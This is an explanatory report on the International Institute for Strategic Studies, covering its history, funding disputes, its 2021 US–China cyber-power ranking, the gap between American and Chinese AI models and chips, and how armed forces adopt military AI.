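# The International Institute for Strategic Studies on Military AI and US–China Technology Competition

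## What the IISS is, what it publishes and who pays for it

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a think tank in London that studies armed forces, war and international security. It is a registered charity with other offices in Washington, Berlin, Singapore and Manama, Bahrain. According to the IISS's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* (2024), it had an average of 163 employees that year, 50 of them in research. Outside the field, it is known mostly for *The Military Balance*, an annual survey of the world's armed forces, and for the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence ministers in Singapore. Its staff also study how armed forces use software and AI, and how the United States and China compete over technology.

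### Origins

The institute grew out of a January 1957 conference on nuclear questions. A group led by the military historian Michael Howard then recommended creating a body to collect and spread information about nuclear weapons and their effects on relations between states. The Institute for Strategic Studies opened in 1958, with the defence journalist Alastair Buchan as its director and the former prime minister Clement Attlee as its president. Its membership was mainly British at first. Australians and Japanese joined the council from 1968, and the institute added "International" to its name in 1971.

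The institute's founders asked how a new weapon changes relations between states, and the institute has since asked the same about other technologies. It has ranked countries by cyber power, meaning their ability to use, defend and attack digital networks for national ends. In the year to September 2024, its Cyber Power and Future Conflict programme held a workshop for heads and commanders of military cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and like-minded countries. A second workshop, on advanced technology, brought defence organisations from 17 countries to Singapore. Such meetings give the institute's analysts access to people who run these systems, which few academics have, but they also make the analysts dependent on the goodwill of the people they write about.

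### Terms

Military AI is machine-learning and related software that armed forces use for tasks ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets. A relatively uncontroversial example is a program that predicts from sensor readings when a helicopter's gearbox will fail.

Military AI becomes contentious when it is used closer to combat. A decision-support system sorts data and recommends actions to a commander, who still makes the decision. For example, the software might rank fifty suspected missile launchers by how likely each is to be real, and an officer would then choose which to strike. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A common example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the transmitter. In practice, the two kinds of system can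 be hard to distinguish, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still formally making the decision.

Two more terms come from nuclear strategy. Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms for fear of each other. Two states are close to it if their missile submarines would survive any attack, because neither could escape retaliation by striking first. Crisis instability is pressure to act first during a confrontation, which makes war by haste or mistake more likely. For example, a government that keeps its missiles in a few known silos and receives a warning of an attack, possibly a false one, has minutes to decide whether to fire the missiles or risk losing them.

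### Publications and the weight they carry

*The Military Balance* has appeared since 1959. Its distributor, Routledge, describes the 2025 edition as an open-source assessment of the forces and equipment of more than 170 countries, with data on defence economics. Raymond Garthoff, an American intelligence analyst when the series began, recalled in a 2004 memoir that the first edition was full of errors because its compilers had worked from published sources of very uneven quality. Garthoff told Buchan about the errors. A much more accurate version followed in November 1960, and Buchan promised to check later editions with the British authorities.

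The book is known for counting military equipment, which is easier for tanks and aircraft than for software. An AI model in a command post does not show up in a satellite photograph, and two armies with the same drones may run very different software on them. The IISS has begun to add judgements of how modern a country's equipment is to *Military Balance+*, the online database it sells alongside the book. The most recent of these cover submarines. Readers cannot check analysts' judgements as they can check a published inventory.

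Staff research papers and book-length "strategic dossiers" contain the institute's own analysis. Recent subjects include long-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific and Europe's capacity to build up its defences. Strategic Comments, a series of short briefings begun in 1995, draws on outside specialists as well as staff. The Singapore office edits the *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment*, which comes out each year at the Shangri-La Dialogue. The 2024 volume included chapters on Chinese disinformation campaigns, joint military exercises and air combat. The institute publishes all of these under its own name.

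*Survival*, the institute's journal, appears six times a year and publishes outside academics and former officials alongside the institute's own staff. Each article presents its author's argument. The editors accept articles they find worth debating, so it would be a mistake to quote one as an IISS finding.

### The Shangri-La Dialogue

The Shangri-La Dialogue began in 2002 and is named after the Singapore hotel where it meets. Singapore hosts it, and the institute organises it, with a preparatory "sherpa" meeting in January. In *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Defence announced that 44 countries and 54 ministerial-level delegates would attend the meeting of 29 to 31 May 2026. Vietnam's president, Tô Lâm, was to give the keynote speech. The rest of the public programme consisted of six plenary sessions and three special sessions, according to Mothership's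 *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026). One discussion that year was about strategic stability.

Much of the business takes place in private. The IISS reports that governments held hundreds of meetings with each other on the sidelines of the 2024 event, which had 581 delegates, and that it helped to arrange more than 90 of them. Acton (2026), writing from Singapore in *Preview*, noted that the arms industry also attends.

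Officials who speak at the institute's conferences speak for their governments. The institute provides the venue and an audience to question them, but it does not vouch for what they say. DW's *Shangri-La conference* (2026) reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called on allies in Asia to spend more on security. His speech was evidence of American policy, or at least of how Washington wanted its policy to be seen. The same is true of a minister's promise that humans will always control weapons.

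### Income

The institute's income in the year to September 2024 was £32.3 million, up from £25.0 million the year before. Most of the rise came from a gift of about £6.0 million from the Japanese government to endow a senior post in Singapore on nuclear arms control. According to the IISS accounts, the main activities differed widely in income and cost.

| Activity, year to September 2024 | Income (£ million) | Spending (£ million) |
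|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, conferences and lectures | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Research programmes | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Publications | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Membership | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The dialogues earned £3.0 million more than they cost, while research and publications together cost £8.1 million more than they earned. All of the dialogue income was unrestricted, so the institute could spend the surplus on anything, including research. Funding for the summits is therefore not really separate from funding for the analysis, even if no summit sponsor sees a research paper in draft.

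Governments provide the most money. That year they gave £8.2 million towards dialogues and lectures and £5.8 million towards research. Together with the Japanese endowment, this was roughly three-fifths of all income; the share is approximate because money received in a year may not match the income recorded for it. Just over three-quarters of the research income was "restricted", meaning that the donor had tied it to a particular purpose. For the Cyber Power and Future Conflict programme, £761,000 out of £766,000 was restricted. Donors who restrict their money have a say in which questions the staff work on, whatever answers the staff reach. Companies House's *The International Institute for Strategic Studies* lists newer accounts, which run to September 2025 and were filed in February 2026.

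Companies also fund the institute. Its description of itself on the website of ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, lists corporate sponsorship as a source of revenue, along with consultancy, sales and host-nation support for conferences. Surf Wiki's *International Institute for Strategic Studies*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, has an undated list of funders giving £100,000 or more. They include Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Rolls-Royce and General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, the maker of the Reaper drone. The same article lists General Atomics Aeronautical's chief executive, Linden Blue, as a member of the institute's Advisory Council, which helps to set the intellectual direction of its work. The funders list is weak evidence of who pays today because it has no date and comes from a copied page, but it is consistent with the institute's own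 account of its revenue.

### The dispute over Bahrain's money

In December 2016 *The Guardian*, working with the pro-democracy group Bahrain Watch, reported on leaked documents showing that the institute had secretly received £25 million from Bahrain's royal family. Bahrain hosts the Manama Dialogue, the institute's Middle East summit. The fullest summary of the documents is in *Think Tanks in the UK 2017* by Transparify, which rates think tanks on how openly they disclose their funding. In 2011 the institute's chief executive and two Bahraini ministers signed a memorandum that barred both sides from revealing its contents without written consent. In a second memorandum, from 2013, Bahrain guaranteed to fund a local office for ten years.

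Estimates of the money's share of the institute's income over the period vary. *The Guardian* put it at more than a quarter, Bahrain Watch at just over a third (£30 million), and a calculation published by Middle East Eye, a news website, at nearly half.

The institute did not dispute that the documents were genuine. It replied that all its contracts, including those with host governments, contain a clause asserting its "absolute intellectual and operational independence", and that it takes no part in advocacy. Such a clause gives staff something to point to if a funder tries to dictate a text, but it does not stop them from avoiding subjects without being told to. LSE (2017) published a commentary on its blog questioning why the leadership had kept the payments secret if it was so sure it could resist pressure from donors.

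Transparify normally gives think tanks between zero and five stars. In February 2017 it announced a new category below zero for the IISS, "deceptive", meaning that an institution's disclosure looks complete but conceals a key donor. The institute received the lowest rating again in 2018. The rating covers only funding disclosure. Transparify says it takes no position on whether think tanks should accept money from any given source, and it did not examine the institute's research. Peter Oborne, who criticised the institute in Middle East Eye, wrote that nobody he had spoken to disputed the quality of that research.

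The best evidence of harm concerns a meeting rather than a publication. Jadaliyya's *The IISS The Myth and Ethics of Think Tank Independence* recounts how, on 30 October 2015, a Yemeni named Almuslimi was about to join a workshop in Manama when a colleague, Al-Hamdani, phoned to say that Bahrain had refused her entry at the airport and that men were going from hotel to hotel looking for him. Almuslimi suspected that Bahrain and the Yemeni government were removing independent Yemeni voices from the event. If he was right, Bahrain changed the discussion by controlling who could take part.

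Since then the institute has published a policy on "financial transparency confidentiality and effectiveness", and its trustees have ultimate oversight of potential donors, according to the IISS annual report. But the 2023–24 accounts still record a £3.5 million donation for the Middle East office and related research in an entry that does not name the donor. Bahrain is a plausible guess, given the 2013 memorandum.

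### Companies as sponsors

Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, may have sponsored the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2024 and 2025, and Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, may have done so in 2026. Neither sponsorship is confirmed. The accounts give the Dialogue's income as a single sum, £5.9 million in 2023–24, and don't name sponsors. Hanwha (2026), a South Korean arms maker, announced that it had taken part in the 2026 Dialogue and listed "AI-driven defense" among the themes, but it could have been a sponsor or only a guest. Companies in any case pay the smaller part. Excluding the governments' contribution, all the dialogues and lectures together received about £2.3 million in 2023–24 and about £0.4 million the year before.

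If the two firms did pay, they would have an obvious interest in a summit where ministers discuss buying AI, since it would put them in the company of their customers. The closest evidence on whether such an interest affects research comes from studies of nuclear policy. *No such thing as a free donation* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks and drew on interviews with people at both the think tanks and their funders. Nearly all of the think tanks took money from nuclear contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and the paper concluded that the money had real effects on intellectual freedom. A sponsorship manager at one contractor said that one main reason for paying was to associate the company's brand with respectable strategic studies. An interviewee said that the degree of censorship varied with the think tank, the country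 and the funder. In one case, a think tank ended a project by recommending the purchase of hardware sold by the contractor involved.

That last case shows the kind of evidence one would want, which is a funder, a project and a conclusion that suits the funder's product. A sponsor's logo at a conference identifies only a funder. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2021), an American online magazine critical of US military policy, conceded that its own figures on nuclear funding did not prove that the money had shaped what think tanks wrote, partly because so few of them disclose who paid for which report. An IISS staff paper that urges armies to buy software faster would suit a company like Palantir and might also be correct, so a reader should look for who funded that particular paper and then check whether its evidence would persuade someone with no financial interest in the conclusion.

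## How the institute compares American and Chinese technological power

The institute's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (June 2021) ranked the United States, China and 13 other countries by cyber power. It put the United States alone in the top tier and China in the second. The report is a net assessment, which compares rival states by weighing their strengths and weaknesses together instead of only counting their forces.

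### How the ranking works

The researchers chose 15 states. Four belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) and three are allies with cyber capabilities of their own (France, Israel and Japan). Another four are countries that the allies regard as threats: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam stood for states at an earlier stage. The team worked from government documents, other open sources and interviews with experts, and assessed every country under the same seven headings, which Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) lists:

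1. Strategy and doctrine
2. Governance, command and control
3. Core cyber-intelligence capability
4. Cyber empowerment and dependence (what a country gains from digital technology, and how far it relies on others for it)
5. Cyber security and resilience
6. Global leadership in cyberspace affairs
7. Offensive cyber capability

The institute then sorted the countries into three tiers. Tier One required world-leading strengths in all seven categories, and Tier Two required them in some. Tier Three was for states with strengths or potential strengths in some categories but significant weaknesses in others. The judgements are mainly qualitative, so readers cannot recompute the tiers from scores.

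Under these definitions, one weak category keeps a country out of the top tier, however strong it is in the others. A country can be in Tier Two whether it leads the world in two categories or six, so placing China and Canada there together does not mean they are equally strong. The tier also included Russia, Britain, France, Israel and Australia.

### China under the seven headings

China announced in its 2015 military strategy and its 2016 cyber strategy that it would compete with the United States in cyberspace. It also reorganised its government to do so. According to the South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*, Xi Jinping took personal charge of the main body for cyber policy and set up a new regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Neither strategy nor governance seems to have held the country back.

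The institute's researchers gave a mixed assessment of China's intelligence capabilities. China ran the world's most extensive system of domestic surveillance and censorship, and it spied abroad on a large scale. But Free Malaysia Today's *China's cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021) reported that the researchers considered China's intelligence analysis "less mature" than that of the Five Eyes countries because ideology and the political goals of Communist Party leaders shaped it. Stolen information is less useful if analysts are afraid to tell leaders what it means. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders have little means of checking it.

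Greg Austin, an IISS senior fellow, told the South China Morning Post that the United States was superior mainly because its digital economy was stronger than China's. China had a billion internet users and companies as large as Tencent and Alibaba, but it depended on American firms such as Microsoft, Oracle and Qualcomm for core internet technology.

The assessment covers AI under the same heading, as part of a country's digital economy. For example, the British chapter of IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* puts the digital economy at 59% of GDP in the United States in 2018, just over 55% in Britain and 46% in Japan. For AI, it counts companies and compares universities' contributions to the field's two leading conferences, where Oxford came seventh and Beijing's Tsinghua University ninth. On that basis it puts Britain about level with China, "at least for now". It also warns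 that a state can lead in one area of AI and be weak in another. Conference papers and start-ups were easy to count in 2020, but they are a poor measure of who can train the largest models, which is how most people compare countries' AI today.

Network security was China's clearest weakness. The researchers found its core defences weak compared with those of the United States and its policies for protecting critical infrastructure still at an early stage. *The Strategic Implications of China's Weak Cyber Defences* (Austin, 2020), published in *Survival* the year before, had set out much of the evidence. China's cyber-security industry was worth about $6 billion in 2018, when IBM's security business alone may have earned $4 billion. Chinese firms put 1.78% of their investment into cyber security, compared with 4.78% in the United States. One Chinese company estimated that the country had 100,000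 cyber-security specialists and would need 1.4 million by 2020.

Companies that sell security have an interest in exaggerating any shortage of it. Austin also cited an international index that ranked China 27th, behind Croatia and Egypt, but this seems a poor measure of which countries could keep out a capable attacker. There is stronger evidence from 2013, when an American company, Mandiant, got inside one of the most secretive hacking units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Since Austin also presented the 2021 ranking to the press, the article and the ranking should probably count as one opinion on this point.

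Robert Hannigan, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, agreed with many of the institute's conclusions but doubted that weak defences would hold China and Russia back much. Western economies are more open, and criminals whom Russia tolerates attack them constantly, while China and Russia face nothing similar from the West. If Hannigan is right, the institute ranks China lower for lacking something it needs less than its rivals do. His argument may hold in peacetime, but in a war the United States would have strong reasons to attack Chinese networks.

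On global leadership, China had the advantage of cheap technology that appealed to developing countries, but it lacked partners. The researchers thought China would have to show that it could work in alliance with other capable states, as the United States does with the Five Eyes.

In its offensive cyber operations, China had stolen intellectual property, run influence campaigns and placed tools in foreign networks for use in a future conflict. The researchers judged that American offensive capability was "probably" more developed than any other country's, but conceded that most of it was undemonstrated. The evidence is lopsided because the world knows about Chinese operations that defenders caught, while the best American ones are presumably still secret. The researchers had to infer the most secret capabilities. For example, they called it "safe to assume" that Britain had kept a world-leading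 ability in cryptography, based on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

The institute expected the American lead in cyber power to last until at least 2030 and named China as the state best placed to join the first tier. To do so, China would first have to build a cyber industry on the American scale and "radically improve" its technical education.

### Objections, and how the forecast looks in 2026

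Beecroft (2021), in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Western newspapers were wrong to treat the ranking as good news. Much Chinese espionage gathers data or secures network access that may become useful only years later, so a ranking at one moment will miss part of its value. China also prefers to operate below the level of open confrontation, where comparing arsenals is not much help. Beecroft expected the effects to become clear over a decade or more.

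Events have partly borne this out. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a 2026 commentary by Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes two Chinese hacking campaigns. In Volt Typhoon, military hackers got into US military installations overseas and gained the ability to sabotage them. In Salt Typhoon, hackers penetrated American telecommunications so thoroughly that, two years later, the US government cannot be confident that they have gone. These are the slow returns that Beecroft had in mind. However, the same objection would apply to any ranking in any year, and it gives no reason to think that China's defences were better than the institute believed. The institute had also looked ahead by making a forecast.

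Another ranking from the same time could give a different impression, since much depends on which categories a team chooses and how it combines them. The Economist's *Digital Dominance* (2020) covered a ranking by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center and described China as "not far behind" the United States. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* objected to tiers altogether.

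The institute's next work on the subject, *Great Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (2022), examined cyber campaigns and did not sort countries into tiers. Its China chapter covers three campaigns against China's political adversaries abroad. This shows how China used its capabilities, which is closer to what Beecroft wanted. A second volume of the ranking followed in 2023. It added ten countries, from Germany to Nigeria, bringing the total to 25, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*. Neither the United States nor China was among the ten, so their 2021 placings did not change.

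The forecast now looks weakest on offence. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that Chinese operations had become stealthier, more agile and more dangerous. It also noted that China makes companies and researchers report software flaws to the government before they tell the public, which gives the state a head start in exploiting them. Dutch military intelligence has since described China as "on an even footing" with the United States in offensive cyber operations. Shah cites that verdict and argues that China is now a peer overall. Shah also argues that Washington is partly responsible for the change, because cuts since 2025 have crippled its main cyber agencies. Nobody could have been expected to foresee those cuts in 2021.

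Shah's case is thinner on defence. The main evidence is that Beijing has begun to stress "technical resilience", which suggests that it still sees a weakness there. Shah also repeats suggestions that several years ago China built its own equivalent of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. Public tests are evidence against this. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A secret state system could be better than a commercial one.

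Under the institute's criteria, China could match the United States in offence and still belong in the second tier because its defences lag. The forecast may well prove correct in 2030, then, even if American telephone companies remain vulnerable to Chinese attacks.

### Export controls and DeepSeek

Dependence on foreign technology was one of the weaknesses that kept China in the second tier, and it is the one that Washington can most easily make worse. It can do so through export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad, here chiefly US limits on advanced chips for China. In the chapter on Britain, the IISS researchers wrote that one such control, a US ban on selling chip technology to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, had damaged the company's products enough to force Britain to exclude it from new 5G networks. They suspected that Washington wanted to curb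 the spread of Chinese technology more than to remove an immediate security risk.

Huawei recovered and, in September 2023, launched a phone with an advanced processor made in China, as Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces how the controls meanwhile spread from chips to the machines that make them, then to remote use of chips through cloud services and, in 2026, to foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

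In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It performed nearly as well as the best closed American models and cost much less to develop. The institute published a Strategic Comment on it by two outside analysts, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model* summarises their argument that US export controls on chips appear to have forced DeepSeek to look for savings, such as better memory management and the use of synthetic (software-generated) training data. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move in and out of memory, so software that moves less data gets more work out of the same chip. A company that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to write such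 software.

The evidence does not show that the controls backfired. Bansemer and Miller wrote only that the chip shortage "likely catalysed some of these innovations", which leaves open how many DeepSeek would have found anyway. Nobody knows what it would have built with all the chips it wanted. American companies can also adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and run them on more and better hardware, so a Chinese gain in efficiency may not narrow the gap for long. R1 showed that the controls had not kept a Chinese company from the frontier, but one model is not enough to tell whether they delayed it.

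### The gap between American and Chinese models

The size of the gap since then depends heavily on the test. Probably the most careful public measurement is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, assigning each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

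CAISI then estimated the abilities from actual results and put them on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds on any given task were roughly twelve times as good. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and CAISI therefore put the lag at about eight months. But the scores on individual tests varied widely:

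| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

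DeepSeek's model looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

Other measures give the gap as a percentage, and these made it look small for most of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. A gap of a few per cent can be compatible with an eight-month gap, because both sides score close to full marks on easier tests, such as those at the top of the table.

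The ranking of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, illustrates this. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At the end of that month, the firm added harder software and research tasks and more unpublished questions to the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scored 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (roughly, "Why are American models ahead again?"), considered the new tests fairer because they are closer to the long, difficult work that people now want from AI. New American releases may account for part of the fall.

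Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from "just a few months", in a DW report, to as much as nine months, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The higher figures seem more credible because they fit the results on hard and unpublished tests. These estimates cover commercial models and don't measure how well the PLA uses them.

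The gap in chips is wider. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the US Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times more powerful than China's best, and that China was falling further behind, in large part because of US export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Both claims can be true, since the controls have plainly not stopped China but may be succeeding if the aim was to keep it some months behind.

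American policy has wavered between these aims. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for what amounts to a 25% fee, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The H200 is less advanced than Nvidia's best chip but much better than what China can get at home. Few seem to have been sold, because rules in both countries appear to be delaying sales, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*.

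The gap also depends on factors other than chips. Chinese developers have learned partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and American companies are now trying to prevent it. 祁 suspects that a newer factor, American laboratories' increasing use of their own models to build the next ones, may matter more. Either development could widen the gap even if the supply of chips stayed the same, so a lag of eight or nine months cannot be attributed to export controls alone.

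## What the institute's analysts find about armed forces adopting AI

A country with excellent AI companies can still have armed forces that use little AI. In the IISS research paper *Software-defined Defence*, Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023) looked for the reasons in the strategies, budgets and procurement audits of the United States, China, Britain, France and Germany.

Most of the institute's evidence on AI concerns plans and purchases. Strategies and contracts show what a government plans to do and what it has agreed to buy, but they don't prove that soldiers have received a working system or that it helps them fight better. Finding out whether it helps requires comparing results with and without it.

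### Separating software from hardware

Software-defined defence means designing forces so that frequently updated software and data determine what the hardware can do. Smartphones already work this way, since their owners get new functions by downloading them. Most weapons do not work this way. Manufacturers usually write an aircraft's code for its particular computers, for example, so new functions often require new computers too.

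Much of a weapon's performance already depends on code. Software performed 8% of the functions of the F-4 fighter in 1960, 45% of the F-16's in 1982 and 80% of the F-22's in 2000. The paper lists 1,700 lines of avionics code for the F-22 and 24,000 for the F-35. Both figures are almost certainly in thousands of lines, but this doesn't affect the fourteenfold increase.

The institute's analysts expect two advantages from separating software from hardware, the first of which is speed. New software can improve a system in weeks or months, while conventional weapons usually wait 12 to 16 years for a mid-life upgrade. In 2022 a US Navy unit, Task Force 59, showed that it could release software every day for a network of uncrewed vessels. If an enemy changes its radar signals, the side that can rewrite its code first has an advantage.

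The other is better use of data. A French reconnaissance satellite takes more than 1,000 high-resolution pictures a day, and analysts can process at most 5% of them. American Predator and Reaper drones brought back 14 hours of video from a mission, and 99% of it went unused until the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, an AI programme for analysing imagery, in 2017. Because software can sort only the data it receives, the institute's analysts want common standards that would let any sensor pass data to any weapon. A drone's camera might spot a vehicle, software would check the sighting against other sensors, and the coordinates would go to whichever battery was in range.

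Today's forces are far from being able to share data easily. The F-22 and the F-35 have incompatible data links, although the US Air Force flies both. At a NATO demonstration in 2019, units of a German armoured brigade could not exchange data, and soldiers sent their reconnaissance reports over their own unsecured mobile phones.

Such failures show the harm incompatible software does. The gains an army would get from the full design are harder to estimate because nobody has built one. Soare and colleagues argue largely from commercial practice, but the analogy is limited because a bad update to fire-control software, unlike one to a phone, may kill someone before it can be corrected. They accept that AI remains "brittle" and that weapons need stricter testing than payroll programs.

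### What governments spend

Figures for promised government spending on military AI are easier to find than figures for actual spending. The table gives the paper's estimates and AI's share of defence spending, calculated from those estimates.

| Country | Defence spending, 2022 ($ billion) | Annual military AI research, 2018–22 ($ billion) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 766.6 | 0.8–2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
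| China | 242.4 | 0.3–1.6 (2020) | 0.1–0.7% |
| Britain | 71.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.6–0.7% |
| Germany | 53.4 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| France | 54.4 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

Soare and colleagues conclude that the United States and China outspend the Europeans by a large margin. The conclusion is well supported for the United States, but for China it depends on which estimate is used. The lowest estimate of Chinese spending is below Britain's, and the paper gives the highest as $2.7 billion in its text but $1.6 billion in its table.

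Estimates of military spending on AI vary widely even for the United States. The 2023 defence budget contained about $875 million for AI, Bloomberg Government estimated $4 billion for 2020, and the analytics firm Govini put AI and autonomy together at up to $50 billion. Some counts include the hardware, networks and labour that go with an AI project, which probably explains much of the difference.

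Governments also fail to spend what they set aside. France's defence ministry left more than €100 million of its 2022 innovation money unspent. Its innovation agency had committed €1.4 billion to 454 projects, but the institute's analysts found no public data suggesting that any had entered service. Some may have done so quietly, but the €1.4 billion is at best a measure of purchases, so it does not show how far French forces have adopted AI.

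### Why armed forces adapt slowly

Defence ministries mostly buy software the way they buy ships. Under this "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and testing comes near the end. Commercial developers write software in small steps and let users try each version. By 2021–22, more than half of the Pentagon's major unclassified programmes had officially adopted such methods. Fewer than a third of those delivered new functions more often than every six months, and fewer than a tenth met the interval of two to four weeks that the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, recommends. Three rounds of improvements to the F-22 took twelve years instead of the planned five.

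Soare and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives. A contractor that owns all the software in an aircraft has little reason to open it to competitors. The sole supplier of mission computers for the Harrier, Hornet and Growler jets produced three software releases in ten years. The American armed services guard their own programmes, so the air force, army and navy each began building a separate version of a network that was supposed to connect them all. Political and military leaders are also uncomfortable letting soldiers help decide what a weapon's software should do, although frequent updates depend on users' reports.

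The paper's strongest evidence is on the United States, because much of it comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the Pentagon for Congress. Comparison with China is difficult because China, unlike the United States, does not publish its delays.

The institute's analysts nevertheless judged that the West's lead was narrowing rapidly. In the United States they found a clear strategy and more than 685 AI projects, but few that had spread across the forces. Users also tended to treat a model's output as fact because the software did not show a confidence level.

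In China, the institute's analysts found 11 guiding documents on AI and a policy of "military–civil fusion", meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology. They found much less AI in use. A report described pilots training against AI opponents in a simulator in 2020. Manufacturers showed several new drones at the 2022 Zhuhai air show, though it was unclear how many relied on AI. Lu Bin, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said the army's data was poor in quality and incomplete or false. The Chinese arms industry had its own monopolies and fragmented bureaucracy, and it depended on imported chips, a weakness the institute had also stressed in its cyber-power ranking.

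This is good evidence that China was spending heavily and planning in detail, but weaker evidence that the gap in usable military AI was closing fast. The institute's analysts doubted that the PLA had yet fielded any fully AI-centred capability.

### Data, networks and skills in Europe

Six months later, Soare (2023) argued in *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* that before AI is of much use to armed forces, they need data that software can read, networks to carry it and people who know how to use both. A vehicle's maintenance log, for example, has to update itself and be open to everyone whose plans depend on the vehicle, so scanning a paper log is not enough.

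Many European forces still recorded the readiness of people and equipment by hand. When the EU wanted to buy ammunition jointly to replace what its members had given Ukraine, governments struggled to report quickly how much they had left. Only France, Germany, Britain and NATO used cloud computing for defence, and only in parts of their organisations. NATO estimated that at least 10% of its workforce would have to be digitally literate by 2030, five times the existing share.

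NATO had set 2030 as the first major milestone for its digital plans, and Soare thought the alliance unlikely to meet it. Officials and companies said in interviews that developing the concept for a digital system takes two to three years. Procurement can double or triple that, and delivery adds another three or four years, so a typical project takes at least a decade. The paper contrasts this with under two years in industry. Soare's forecast does not depend on that figure, which comes from a newspaper article about small businesses and is a poor comparison for a defence ministry.

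Spending is an unreliable guide to progress here too. Britain spent 8.3% of its defence budget on digital systems in 2022–23, a larger share than the United States (6.8%), Germany (2.0–2.6%) or Spain (0.4%). But Soare and colleagues reported that 47% of Britain's digital spending in 2021–22 went on upgrading and replacing three core systems, so a country's digital budget can be large because its old systems are expensive to replace.

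More recent work describes much the same problem. In *Caught Between*, written for the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, Raska (2026) observed that drones and AI can change within months, while doctrine, procurement and force structures take years. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain's new government has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI, though these are still plans. Britain has also begun a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors and weapons. *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, warns that allies' algorithms may interpret the same information differently, a problem that common data formats would not fix.

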